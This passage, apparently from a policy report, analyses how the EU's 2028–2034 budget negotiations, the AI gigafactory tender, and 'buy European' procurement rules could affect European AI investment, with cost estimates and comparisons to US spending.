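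Parliament has concentrated on the size of the programmes. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that its industry committee backed €200 billion for Horizon Europe on 10 November 2026. That sum is in current prices. In 2025 prices it is €177 billion, which is easy to mistake for the Commission's €175 billion in current prices. If AI's share of research grants stayed the same, AI researchers would get about 14% more than under the Commission's plan, even with no money reserved for AI.

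The most ambitious earmark comes from the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, whose *Amendments to the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe* (2026) would reserve at least 25% of the whole EU budget for critical technologies, including AI, connectivity and semiconductors. A quarter of the Commission's proposed total would be about €500 billion, more than the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe combined. Governments could only meet the target by taking money from farms and regions or, as seems more likely, by defining "critical technologies" very broadly.

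### What Costa's box would do

Costa proposed a budget of €1.78 trillion, €204 billion or about 10% less than the Commission wanted. The competitiveness heading would lose about 16%, according to Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) in *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*, published by China's state news agency Xinhua. The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) reports that external action would lose 21%. The rest of the budget, most of it for farms and regions, must therefore lose less than 10%.

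The Commission had put €589.6 billion under the competitiveness heading. A 16% cut removes about €94 billion, nearly half of the total reduction, from a heading with 30% of the money. In June, Cyprus had already proposed cutting the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe by 4% each while trimming the total by only about 2%, according to Science|Business' *Council budget proposal for the Framework Programme*. Agence Europe judged in *Cyprus Presidency unveils Negotiating Box with figures* that the Cypriot text clearly favoured the countries defending regional money.

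Costa presents the same box as a large increase, which is also correct. Compared with the 2021–2027 budget, competitiveness spending would rise by 120% and Horizon Europe by 57%, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). A 57% rise from €93 billion would give Horizon Europe about €146 billion, 17% less than the Commission proposed. This estimate uses rounded figures, and Costa's team may have started from a slightly different base, but the result is consistent with the cut to the heading as a whole.

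| Version | Whole budget, current prices | Horizon Europe, current prices |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €1.99 trillion | €175 billion |
| Cypriot presidency, June 2026 | about €1.95 trillion | €167.9 billion |
| Costa, November 2026 | €1.78 trillion | about €146 billion |
| Parliament, April 2026 (Horizon figure: industry committee, November) | 1.27% of national income, plus debt repayments | €200 billion |

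Neither Xinhua nor The Brussels Times gives a figure for the digital window in Costa's negotiating box. If the 16% cut fell evenly, the window would shrink from €51.5 billion to about €43 billion, or €6.2 billion a year. If governments spared the security, defence and space window and the rest of the fund absorbed its share of the cut, digital technology would keep about €34 billion, or €4.8 billion a year. The second case is probably too pessimistic, because defence seems to have been cut too. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, complained that Costa had cut both competitiveness and defence too far. But defence has more powerful backers than AI, so the digital window could well end up somewhat below €43 billion.

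### Who wants cuts, and who wants protection?

Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden want a smaller budget. Most pay in more than they get back. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, considers even Costa's version too large and rejects new EU debt. The Dutch also want to keep the rebate on their contributions. Yet Merz and Orpo would like a bigger share of the budget to go to competitiveness and defence, so the cuts would have to come from farming and regional funds.

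The 17 Friends of Cohesion, who include Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, defend that money. They have reason to object, because Costa would cut both farm income support and regional funding below today's levels after inflation. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, refuses a deal in which her country pays more and receives less. France belongs to neither camp. Its president, Emmanuel Macron, called Costa's cuts a "strategic mistake" because they would limit investment in European industry.

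AI has sympathisers in all of these groups but is nobody's first priority. The frugal countries support spending on AI but object to the size of the total budget. The Friends of Cohesion might accept more AI money if it came on top of the regional funds, but the frugal countries will not pay for that. The letter began in Poland, and the Polish prime minister responded with an AI summit, yet in the budget talks Poland sides with the countries protecting the funds that compete most directly with the Competitiveness Fund. Polish regions can be fairly sure of receiving regional funds, while a Polish laboratory might lose a competition against laboratories in Munich and Paris.

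Costa hopes to ease the conflict with five new sources of revenue, including a tax on the digital services of large companies. Together with existing sources, they could raise about €60 billion a year, so that average national contributions would rise only from 0.80% to 0.82% of national income. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, thinks the digital tax would hurt European competitiveness, and Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, fears American retaliation. Some of the money for making Europe less dependent on American technology firms would thus come from taxing those firms, which is logical but lets the American government influence whether Europe receives the money.

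Parliament's negotiators rejected Costa's box immediately. By their calculation, it amounts to 0.97% of the EU's gross national income, excluding repayment of the pandemic recovery debt, compared with 1.11% for the current budget when leaders agreed it in 2020. Parliament wants 1.27%. Siegfried Mureșan, one of the negotiators, warned that Parliament's consent "should not be taken for granted", according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). On the eve of the summit, MEPs again threatened to withhold approval without a bigger budget, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026).

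The threat is partly credible. MEPs made a similar one in 2020 and obtained about €16 billion extra, including €4 billion for Horizon Europe. A similar gain would help researchers but would close only a small part of the gap between 0.97% and 1.27%.

### The failed summit and what followed

Leaders met on 26 November for a planned two-day summit but gave up early on 27 November, after more than 12 hours, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) reports. Costa had arranged meetings in small groups, and Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria skipped some of them in protest at the format. A diplomat told Euronews there had been "a lot of political theatre" and little detailed negotiation.

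A dispute over financing Ukraine made the budget even harder to agree on. On 18 November, the day The54 released their letter, the Commission proposed lending Ukraine up to another €45 billion in 2027. Merz said that Germany would support the long-term budget only if all 27 countries helped to finance Ukraine, but the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia wanted to stay out. AI funding from the long-term budget may therefore depend on whether these three countries agree in 2026 to guarantee the loan.

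The leaders will try again in Brussels on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year so that legislators can finish the programme laws in 2027 and funding can start in January 2028. Macron says he could not conclude the talks after December because of France's presidential election on 18 April and 2 May 2027, and that his successor would take over in the second half of the year. One candidate, Marine Le Pen, has promised to halve France's net contribution. Meloni and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, say they are not bound by any deadline.

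Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) says a deal this year is in serious doubt. On 8 December, Euronews' *How the European Commission is quietly steering the EU budget talks* (2026) reported that Costa was relying more and more on the Commission to drive the negotiations, and that no national leader had stepped in to mediate. It also reported that the frugal countries accused Costa and the Commission of siding with the Friends of Cohesion. If the accusation is right, the next negotiating box is unlikely to restore much of the competitiveness money.

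A late budget deal would hurt AI more than farming. Farm payments already have recipients and an established system, while the Competitiveness Fund still needs committees and its first work programmes. Few chip buyers can wait an extra year without changing their plans.

### Could €7.4 billion a year become €100 billion?

The signatories want EU money to attract a multiple of itself in private investment. The Commission's digital window comes to about €7.4 billion a year. Suppose that being "visible from Washington and Beijing" would take €100 billion a year in total investment, roughly half of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. Other investors would then have to supply €92.6 billion a year, or about €12.6 for each euro from the EU.

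That assumes the EU spends the entire digital window on AI. The required ratio rises quickly if it doesn't.

| Public money spent on AI | € billion a year | Other euros needed for each public euro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole digital window, as the Commission proposed | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Whole window after an even 16% cut | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| Half of the Commission's window | 3.7 | 26.2 |
| A third of the Commission's window | 2.5 | 39.8 |

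The EU has reported ratios of this size before. The European Fund for Strategic Investments, which ran from 2015 to 2020, combined guarantees from the EU budget with money from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. Each euro of protection against losses was meant to let the bank lend about three, which would attract enough other investment to fund projects worth about fifteen. By the end of 2020 the two institutions had put up €33.5 billion and expected about €547 billion of investment, or roughly €15 of other money per euro. Its successor, InvestEU, aimed for around €372 billion from a guarantee of €26.2 billion, or about €13 of other money per euro.

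€12.6 is within the range that EU institutions have claimed, but their figures count the full value of every project that received some support, including the part that investors would have paid for anyway. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found in 2019 that some of the reported investment was overstated and that the older fund had partly replaced other public financing. The guarantees certainly caused less than €15 of investment per euro, but nobody knows how much less.

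Guarantees also suit only some AI projects. A bank will lend to a data centre with long contracts and paying customers if the EU agrees to cover part of any losses. Banks won't lend to university groups, and they rarely lend to start-ups with no revenue, so these need grants or investors who buy shares. A grant that covers 70% of a company's project brings in 43 cents of the company's own money for each public euro, while one that covers all of a university's costs brings in no other money at first, though the research may later attract a lot.

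The fund's law would allow grants, loans, guarantees, share purchases and public procurement, so the average amount of other money brought in per public euro would depend on the mix. If half the digital window went on grants that each brought in one euro per public euro, and half on instruments that each brought in fourteen, the average would be €7.50, and total investment in all digital technology would reach about €63 billion a year. Reaching €100 billion for AI alone looks unattainable unless private investors are already eager to build, in which case the EU's contribution matters less.

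ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* reports that ministers want public-private partnerships to run parts of the fund where that works best. These partnerships may attract private money, since companies are more likely to invest in a programme they help shape, but they also give established companies influence over what the programme funds.

Even a correct ratio would compare two different kinds of spending, European public money and American corporate investment. Microsoft owns the chips it buys and expects customers to pay for their use, while an EU grant for a doctoral student or an open dataset funds work that many others can use and that may never earn revenue. A company can also put tens of billions into a few sites, while the EU usually spreads its grants across many countries and recipients. The EU's figures are also commitments, which it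 often pays out over several years. It would be fair to compare the €7.4 billion a year with public spending by the US and China, and American investment in data centres with what European companies invest. The gap in corporate investment is the larger problem, and the EU budget can do only a little about it.

### Will money that Europe does not secure now be absent until 2035?

Taken literally, the signatories' claim is wrong, as the current budget shows. The Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories in 2025, in the fifth year of a budget drawn up without any such plan. It also changed its digital work programme for 2025–2027 while it was running, as described in the European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme amended to support the deployment of innovative digital capacities*. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, which dates from 2024, works mainly by steering money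 already in other programmes. Its *STEP Annual Report 2025* puts EU funding for digital, clean, biological and defence technologies at €23.9 billion.

The next budget may be somewhat more flexible. Under the Cypriot box, Parliament and the Council could depart from a programme's planned seven-year total by up to 20%, although that figure is still in brackets. For a fund of €234.3 billion, 20% is about €47 billion, almost as much as the digital window. Any increase would have to come from other programmes, because the ceilings would stay the same. The box also contains a reserve of about €2 billion a year for unforeseen needs, which is too small to matter much for AI.

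Governments could revise the spending ceilings. The Council of the EU text provides for a revision if the treaties change, Cyprus reunifies or new countries join, and it is quite possible that at least one will join before 2034. But the 2024 revision gives little reason to wait for another. The Commission had asked for €10 billion of new money for strategic technologies. Leaders granted €1.5 billion, all for defence research, and cut about €2 billion from Horizon Europe to help pay for other things. Most of the new money went to Ukraine. Reopening the budget could bring AI more money, but it could also cut what AI already has, so no funding in a seven-year plan is fully secure.

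The EU could also borrow jointly. It borrowed on a huge scale for the pandemic recovery and has arranged a €90 billion loan for Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Leaders agreed both times because they all recognised an emergency. Falling behind slowly in AI has not had that effect, and Merz's refusal of new debt probably rules out a large AI loan for now. That could change within weeks if an American administration cut off access to AI for months during a trade dispute.

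National budgets are the biggest exception. The EU budget is about 1% of national income, whereas governments together spend close to half. If Germany alone spent an extra 0.1% of its output on AI, that would be about €4.5 billion a year, more than half of the proposed digital window. *The EU's multiannual financial framework for 2028-2034* (2026), from the French think tank IDDRI, also points out that the EU budget is not the only instrument for investment. But Germany and France can afford national spending much better than Bulgaria can, and governments that fund AI separately tend to build separate systems, which is how Europe came to have 35 national language models.

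The claim is therefore most nearly true of a large, steady stream of EU money open to researchers and companies in every member state. Leaders rarely create such a stream between budgets. Under the Cypriot box, the Commission would present the long-term budget after this one before July 2032, so the next regular opportunity to argue for such funding is less than six years away, although the money would arrive only in 2035.

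### Should the EU reserve money for one technology?

Other interests already have guaranteed minimums, which is a good practical argument for giving AI one. The Cypriot negotiating box reserves at least €261 billion for farm income support and at least €195 billion for less developed regions. At least 35% of spending, excluding defence and security, must support climate and environmental aims. The budget as a whole has no target for digital technology. Money without a minimum is the easiest to cut when leaders look for savings, and Cyprus and Costa both cut the competitiveness heading.

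Predictable funding is also valuable in itself. Seven university associations argue in EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026) that researchers need a protected budget and steady annual funding to build teams. They want this for all of Horizon Europe, and some would probably object if AI were protected at the expense of history or chemistry. But their argument applies especially to AI, because a laboratory competing with American salaries will struggle to recruit people if its funding depends on next year's work programme.

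However, seven years is a long time in AI. The Commission drafted its proposal in mid-2025, and the EU will spend the last of the money after 2034. A budget line for AI written in 2026 would reflect what AI needed that year, which is mostly chips. By 2031 the main shortage might be of electricity, or of trained staff in small companies. Reserving money for a data centre is a poor use of funds if it then waits four years for a grid connection. Malta made a similar point when it asked for investment in power supply and grids alongside digital technology.

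Reservations also encourage relabelling, because an AI target gives every ministry and university a reason to describe its projects as AI. The EU had a climate target for its 2014–2020 budget, and the Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the Commission had overstated climate spending in that budget by at least €72 billion. An AI target would be even easier to meet on paper, because almost any software project contains some AI.

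DIGITALEUROPE would instead let AI projects draw on all four of the fund's windows. This makes sense, since hospitals, weapons and power grids all use AI, and the digital window is less than a quarter of the fund. But it would also make total AI spending harder to count, because a government could inflate its figure by including every project that uses an algorithm.

A modest minimum for AI inside the digital window seems better than a large fixed line or no line at all. The minimum could be a third of the Commission's window, about €17 billion or €2.5 billion a year, and cover only a narrow set of items such as compute, model development and AI research posts. Ministers already want the fund's committee to hold an extra meeting three years after the start, which would be a good time to raise or drop the minimum. The sum would be too small to attract notice in Washington, but European laboratories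 could plan around it. The54 could ask for it in the fund's law even if the December summit fails.

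## What can the EU do for AI before 2028?

Before 2028, the EU can choose who will build its AI gigafactories, but the first of these data centres will probably not start running until mid-2028. Public bodies could start buying from European AI providers sooner, as The54 ask.

### AI factories and AI gigafactories

An AI factory is a public supercomputing centre whose staff help researchers, start-ups and small companies train and use AI models. Start-ups and small companies get this support free. EuroHPC JU, the partnership of the EU and national governments that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries and puts the investment at €2.6 billion. The most powerful system, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips.

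A gigafactory should eventually have three to four times as much, enough to develop very large models and run them for many users. It would also be a different kind of business, owned by companies that would sell computing time to anyone who passes a security check, with the EU and national governments among the customers. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes of gigafactory.

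| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Indicative power at opening | 15–30 megawatts | 20–50 megawatts |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

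At opening, a medium gigafactory could be barely larger than JUPITER. It would reach gigafactory scale only after an expansion that depends on the next long-term budget. Press reports have tended to describe the sites at their final size, and have sometimes overstated even that. For example, Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) gives each site at least 100,000 chips, which fits only the three large ones.

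The largest operating AI data centre is Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it had about 946 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. A large gigafactory at its minimum full size would have 16% of that, and a medium one 13%. All seven gigafactories in the European programme would together have 930 megawatts, about as much as Colossus 2, but several years later. This comparison may slightly overstate Europe's capacity, because EuroHPC JU's definition of IT load seems to include some cooling and backup systems.

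The seven sites would have chips equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s, compared with roughly 850,000 in the EU now. That would be a useful addition, but other companies are building much more. The gigafactories' minimum power capacity is less than 5% of the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts by 2031. A large gigafactory would also arrive late by American standards. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI assembled 100,000 H100s at the first Colossus site in about four months.

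These are minimums, and bidders may build as much as they like. Dosi (2026) reports in *Gigafactory IA in Europa* that a French consortium called AION wants a one-gigawatt site, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. The EU would not pay extra for the additional size, so AION would have to find customers and lenders for nearly all of it.

### Who pays?

The regulation behind the programme let the EU either help pay for the computing equipment or promise to buy computing time, and EuroHPC JU chose to buy time. A consortium therefore has to raise the money, build the site and pass a technical audit first. The EU and the governments involved then pay over five years, at a price agreed in advance. Taxpayers lose little if a site never opens, but the builders must convince banks and investors before receiving any public money.

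The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and participating governments must contribute at least as much. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* gives the split as 17% from the EU, 17% from member states and 66% from industry. Industry's share of the total cost is higher, because these percentages apply only to the equipment, and the consortium also pays for the building and running costs, including electricity.

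The cap matters most for the large sites. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. Even if all of a €5 billion investment went to equipment, the site would qualify for only €850 million.

The EU has €1 billion available under its current budget, €400 million for the medium sites and €600 million for the large ones. National governments would add at least as much. Another €4 billion would have to come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, again matched by national governments. That would bring public money to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for €20 billion from private investors. The letter's "tens of billions" for gigafactories therefore describes the plan correctly but overstates what the EU has allocated, which is €1 billion, or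 about what Amazon plans to spend in two days in 2026.

Public money buys a correspondingly small share of the computing time. A medium site with 25,000 H100-equivalents can supply about 1.1 billion chip-hours in five years. Assuming a price of €2 per chip-hour, the €200 million from the EU and the host country buys 100 million chip-hours, or 9% of the total. For a large site, the share is 11%. Higher prices would reduce both shares, and much of the time will cost more than time on a chip alone, because EuroHPC JU also wants development tools and ready-made AI services.

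EuroHPC JU has tried to protect public buyers from overpaying. Operators must offer volume discounts, and during the expansion they may not charge more per unit of computing performance than in their original offer. This price cap is weaker than it sounds because computing has become cheaper every year for decades, so charging no more per unit in 2029 than in 2026 should cost an operator very little.

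### How EuroHPC JU chooses the sites

EuroHPC JU opened the call on 30 July 2026. An earlier, informal round drew 76 proposals from 16 countries. At that time, the Commission expected to fund four or five sites, but the current plan is for up to seven, in at least seven member states.

Each bid must first meet basic requirements, such as a credible way to get the minimum number of chips and a coordinator that Europeans control. Independent experts then help score its technical quality, likely impact, finances, scale and the price of its services. EuroHPC JU ranks the bids for each size and offers contracts from the top down until the EU money runs out.

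National governments have a strong influence before any expert reads a bid, because a project needs at least one government to match the EU's money. According to european.cloud (2026), 18 member states had joined the procurement by the summer. The others still had to find the money. On 5 November 2026, an update to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites, which had already moved from 12 November to 3 December, did not change. Everyone who had started or submitted a bid had to enter it again through a new link.

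The field of bidders was still changing in December:

- Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, which Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, says had no location in mid-November.
- Vodafone and Ionos have left the group led by the German construction company Hochtief, as Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, reported on 4 December, citing Handelsblatt.
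- The French computer maker Bull has signed a memorandum with the Czech operator ČRA for a site in the Czech Republic, according to Boero (2026), in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*.
- Telefónica, Santander, the construction group ACS and the Catalan government are behind a Spanish bid. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA, lejos de cumplir* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

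In July, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) also named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, among the contenders. By November, Telekom had still not decided to invest.

A bid across several countries, like the Nordic-Baltic one, is politically attractive because a small country can host a site without paying for a whole gigafactory. But one of the sites must reach 75,000 chips on its own. The EU pays according to the number of chips at each site, so most of the money goes to the country with the biggest site.

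EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) projected selection in early 2027 and operations within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives the target as mid-2028. The organisers have since moved the deadlines, so the medium sites may well open later in 2028. The expansion could begin once new money is available and take up to another 12 months, so no site would reach full size before 2029.

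### Who will use the capacity?

Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, says that public purchases will fill at most 10 to 15% of a gigafactory, although the original idea was 30 to 35%. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* ("Sold out", November 2026) that Höttges's investors cannot finance a site on those terms. The original 30 to 35% is close to the 34% of equipment costs that the EU and governments would cover together. But Höttges is probably right that the public share of the actual business is small, since his 10 to 15% is close to the 9 to 11% of chip-hours estimated above.

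Höttges also complained that operators must keep 60% of capacity free for the public sector. He may have been thinking of a figure in the description of the large sites, where 60% of the *purchased* time goes to computing infrastructure and development tools and the rest to finished AI services. EuroHPC JU expects public users' work to run alongside everyone else's, with priority for exceptionally heavy jobs only where possible.

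Telekom's own experience suggests that demand exists, at least on a smaller scale. The company opened an AI data centre in Munich in February 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion, and by November it had sold all the capacity. Siemens and Daimler Truck use it, and developers train the German language model Soofi there. Telekom is now doubling the number of chips for just under €250 million, which will bring the site to 20 megawatts, less than a seventh of the power of a large gigafactory. Ferri Abolhassan, the board member in charge, says money, land and even power are available, and the hard part is finding customers who will keep the chips in use.

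*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, points out that the customers big enough to fill a gigafactory quickly are mostly American. EuroHPC JU lets large foreign cloud companies be anchor customers and run their part of the site outside most of the sovereignty rules. Data-centre operators already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because such contracts pay back the investment sooner. A gigafactory could therefore open with European owners and European public subsidies in the form of guaranteed orders, while an American company sells most of the site's computing time to Europeans.

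To address this, the organisers require bidders to show evidence of customer interest and a dated plan for bringing in more European users. Screening of end users covers the whole site, including the part that a foreign cloud company rents. A public body must also approve any agreement with a foreign customer that could threaten the EU's interests. These rules should prevent the worst cases, such as a hostile government's contractor renting thousands of chips. But they cannot create European demand, and a site with an American anchor customer and a ten-year plan to replace that customer is probably better than an empty one.

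There is also some risk that very large sites won't suit Europe's needs. Open Future argues that building them ahead of demand steers the EU's AI industry towards models that need such sites. If European companies mostly adapt existing models and run them close to their factories and hospitals, several dozen sites like the one in Munich would serve them better.

### American chips, European electricity

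Almost all the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get the chips, but these are not orders. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to introduce European chips during the expansion and asks them to have a European software system running within four years of opening, which would be around 2032.

This dependence differs from the one that Europeans noticed in June 2026, when an American order cut off their access to two Claude models. The American government cannot remove chips once they are installed in Oulu, but it could stop further deliveries, spare parts or software updates, and the chips would lose their value within a few years anyway. A gigafactory would therefore give Europe perhaps a year or two to react to a cut-off, but it would not make Europe independent.

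European alternatives are at an early stage. The Chips JU, a sister organisation of EuroHPC JU for semiconductors, plans to spend about €140 million of EU money on European AI chips, with a similar amount from governments. Half of the EU money would let groups of public buyers purchase and install prototypes. This is a sensible way to test the chips, and it gives their makers a first customer. The sum is tiny compared with what even one gigafactory will spend on foreign chips.

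Europe's expensive electricity is a manageable problem. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for power as American ones. A site that runs at 150 megawatts all year uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours. If each kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents more than in America, the operator pays roughly €66 million a year extra, or €330 million over five years. That is a substantial sum, but the site itself costs €4–5 billion, mostly for equipment whose price is similar everywhere. Höttges told journalists that neither location nor power limited his plans. Northern Europe's cheap electricity would help the Nordic-Baltic group but would not lower the price of chips.

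Delay probably does more damage. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, more than three years before any of them is likely to open. Bidders must choose equipment and estimate prices for chips that do not yet exist. They also lose partners while they wait for governments to find their share of the money. Hochtief's group has just lost Vodafone and Ionos, although both may have had other reasons to leave.

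### Buying from European providers

A start-up that needs income in 2027 would gain more from a government contract than from a gigafactory in 2028. Orders bring in money without diluting the founders' shares, and they help persuade the next customer. The demand to buy European is also cheaper for the EU to meet, because it redirects money that public bodies will spend on software anyway.

The letter asks that governments "act as anchor customers", but the EU's own institutions are too small to contribute much. In October 2025 the Commission opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year. National, regional and local authorities matter far more. Public purchases of all kinds come to about 14% of the EU's economic output, so the request is larger than it sounds.

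A public buyer can favour European providers by adding a percentage to the price of non-European offers when it compares bids. Suppose an American company offers a translation system for €10 million and a European company offers one for €11 million. With a 15% preference, the buyer treats the American offer as though it cost €11.5 million, so the European company wins and taxpayers pay €1 million more. If the European company had asked for €12 million, it would have lost. The percentage therefore limits the extra cost of any single contract, though European bidders may learn to raise their prices by almost that much.

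Buyers can also give points for qualities that European providers are more likely to have. In its cloud tender, the Commission set minimum levels for eight aspects of sovereignty, such as which country's law applies to the provider and where its technology comes from. Bidders could earn more points by exceeding those levels. The most direct method is to exclude foreign companies or reserve a share of contracts for European ones.

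### What counts as a European company?

The gigafactory tender is the most detailed recent answer and an example of a preference rule in use. The coordinator, the company that leads a consortium, must be legally established in the EU and controlled by EU companies or citizens. EuroHPC JU counts control in almost any form. It considers majority shareholdings, traced up to the final owners, as well as veto rights, board seats, and loans or commercial contracts that give an outsider decisive influence.

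The company that hosts and operates the site must be established in the EU, and its staff or the coordinator's must do the critical technical work there. The other partners can come from any country in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes the United States. EuroHPC JU explains that the EU market may not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs. Nscale, which is British, can therefore join the Nordic-Baltic bid but could not lead it.

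The strict test would produce some awkward results if it were applied to ordinary AI contracts. OVHcloud, which its founder's family controls, would pass easily. ElevenLabs has Polish founders but might well fail, because its parent company and many of its investors are American. If the test considered only where a company is established, ElevenLabs could qualify through a European subsidiary, but so could Microsoft, which has a large one in Ireland. Any definition that excludes Microsoft will probably also exclude some companies that the signatories consider European successes.

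A test based on who controls a company makes sense when the worry is that a foreign government might order a supplier to stop supplying Europe. It is less suitable for industrial policy, because an American-owned laboratory in Paris with 500 engineers may do more for European AI than a European-owned reseller of American software.

### What do EU and world trade rules allow?

Under EU law, a public buyer must treat companies from all member states equally, so a German city cannot prefer a German provider to a French one. A foreign company's subsidiary in the EU normally counts as an EU company. Companies based outside the EU have weaker rights, which vary by country. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Kolin*, a case about a Turkish construction firm, that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU cannot demand equal treatment.

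The United States and the EU have both joined the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open many of their larger public contracts to each other's companies. Members also may not treat a locally established supplier worse because it has foreign owners. China has not joined, so a simple "buy European" rule is easiest to apply against Chinese companies, but the letter's signatories are mainly worried about American ones.

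Buyers do have some room to exclude foreign suppliers. The agreement has an exception for national security, does not cover every public body or service, and applies only above certain contract values. EuroHPC JU stated in its specifications that the agreement did not apply to the gigafactories, and it restricted access under the EU's own financial rules, which allow this to protect security and public order. The Commission could hardly do the same for all its software, because security is a plausible reason to exclude a foreign supplier from a power grid's control system but not from software that stores the minutes of a fisheries committee. The Commission's purchases are among those the EU has opened under the agreement, so the "current EU IT budgets" in the letter include some of the money that is legally hardest to redirect.

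### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package groups laws on cloud computing, AI infrastructure and chips. The central part for AI is the Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission announced the Act in April 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits. It also planned a common policy on how public bodies buy cloud services. At present each ministry or city decides how much sovereignty it needs, which makes it hard for small providers to sell to all of them.

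Open Future cited the Act's impact assessment on 9 September 2026, so the Commission had released the proposal by then. Parliament and the Council usually take more than a year to negotiate a law of this size, and public bodies then need time to change their tenders and wait for existing contracts to end. The Act is therefore unlikely to bring European AI companies many orders before 2028, though it could matter a lot in the 2030s.

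Buyers who want to move faster must use the existing rules, which already let them divide large contracts into smaller ones that a start-up could win, ask for open standards so that changing supplier is cheaper, and pay for trials. This takes more effort than renewing a contract with Microsoft.

### EuroStack and its critics

The best-known supporter of buying European is EuroStack, a group of technology companies and campaigners that wrote to the Commission in 2025. Its backers included OVHcloud. The "stack" is the set of products a digital service needs, from chips and data centres to cloud software and AI models. EuroStack wants public bodies to be formally required to meet part of their needs with European-led products, which could still contain some foreign components. It also wants a public fund for infrastructure, and it wants European providers to combine their products so that a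 buyer can get a complete system instead of assembling one from ten small suppliers.

EuroStack argues that subsidies achieve little without customers. An American cloud company can spread its development costs over millions of users, so it can offer more for the same price, which attracts more users. European providers have only about 15% of their home cloud market. A few large public orders would let them invest and lower their prices, and after some years they might no longer need help. American governments did something similar when they bought early microchips for missiles and spacecraft.

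The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the preference ends or the protected companies compete with each other. A provider with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve, and governments find it hard to drop a domestic supplier that employs many voters. In the meantime, doctors and tax officials would have to use the weaker product, and the contract price would not include the time they lost. That loss could be large in AI, because the best models improve so quickly that a contract for a slightly worse one can look bad within months.

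Retaliation is another danger. European companies such as SAP sell software to public bodies in the United States, and a broad European preference would give the American government an excuse to exclude them.

The effect of preferring European products depends largely on the product. In translation, a preference might not disadvantage buyers, since DeepL competes with the largest American companies and would often win without one. But the leading general-purpose models for writing and checking software are American, and a public body that insisted on a European one would get noticeably weaker results. A single quota for all digital purchases, which EuroStack's proposal tends to imply, would put the most pressure on buyers where European products are weakest.

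It would probably be better to base the requirement on what the buyer needs. A hospital could demand that its AI service keep working for at least a year if a foreign government ordered the supplier to stop, and test this before signing. A European provider could usually meet that condition, and so could a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. An American developer could also meet it by giving a European operator a copy of the model and the right to run it, though the US government might forbid that. Such a clause is easier to defend under trade rules than a nationality test, and hospitals could put it in their tenders in 2027.

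## Do EU digital rules hold AI companies back?

EU rules probably slow some European AI companies, especially small ones, but they account for only a minor part of the gap with the United States. The most expensive duties in the AI Act do not apply until December 2027, so they can hardly have caused a gap in compute that opened mostly in 2023 and 2024. EU data-protection law has applied since 2018, and there is better evidence that it hurt small technology firms.

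The signatories call the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start", but only its AI part has become law. The part on personal data, which matters more for training models, is still a proposal.

### What the AI Act requires

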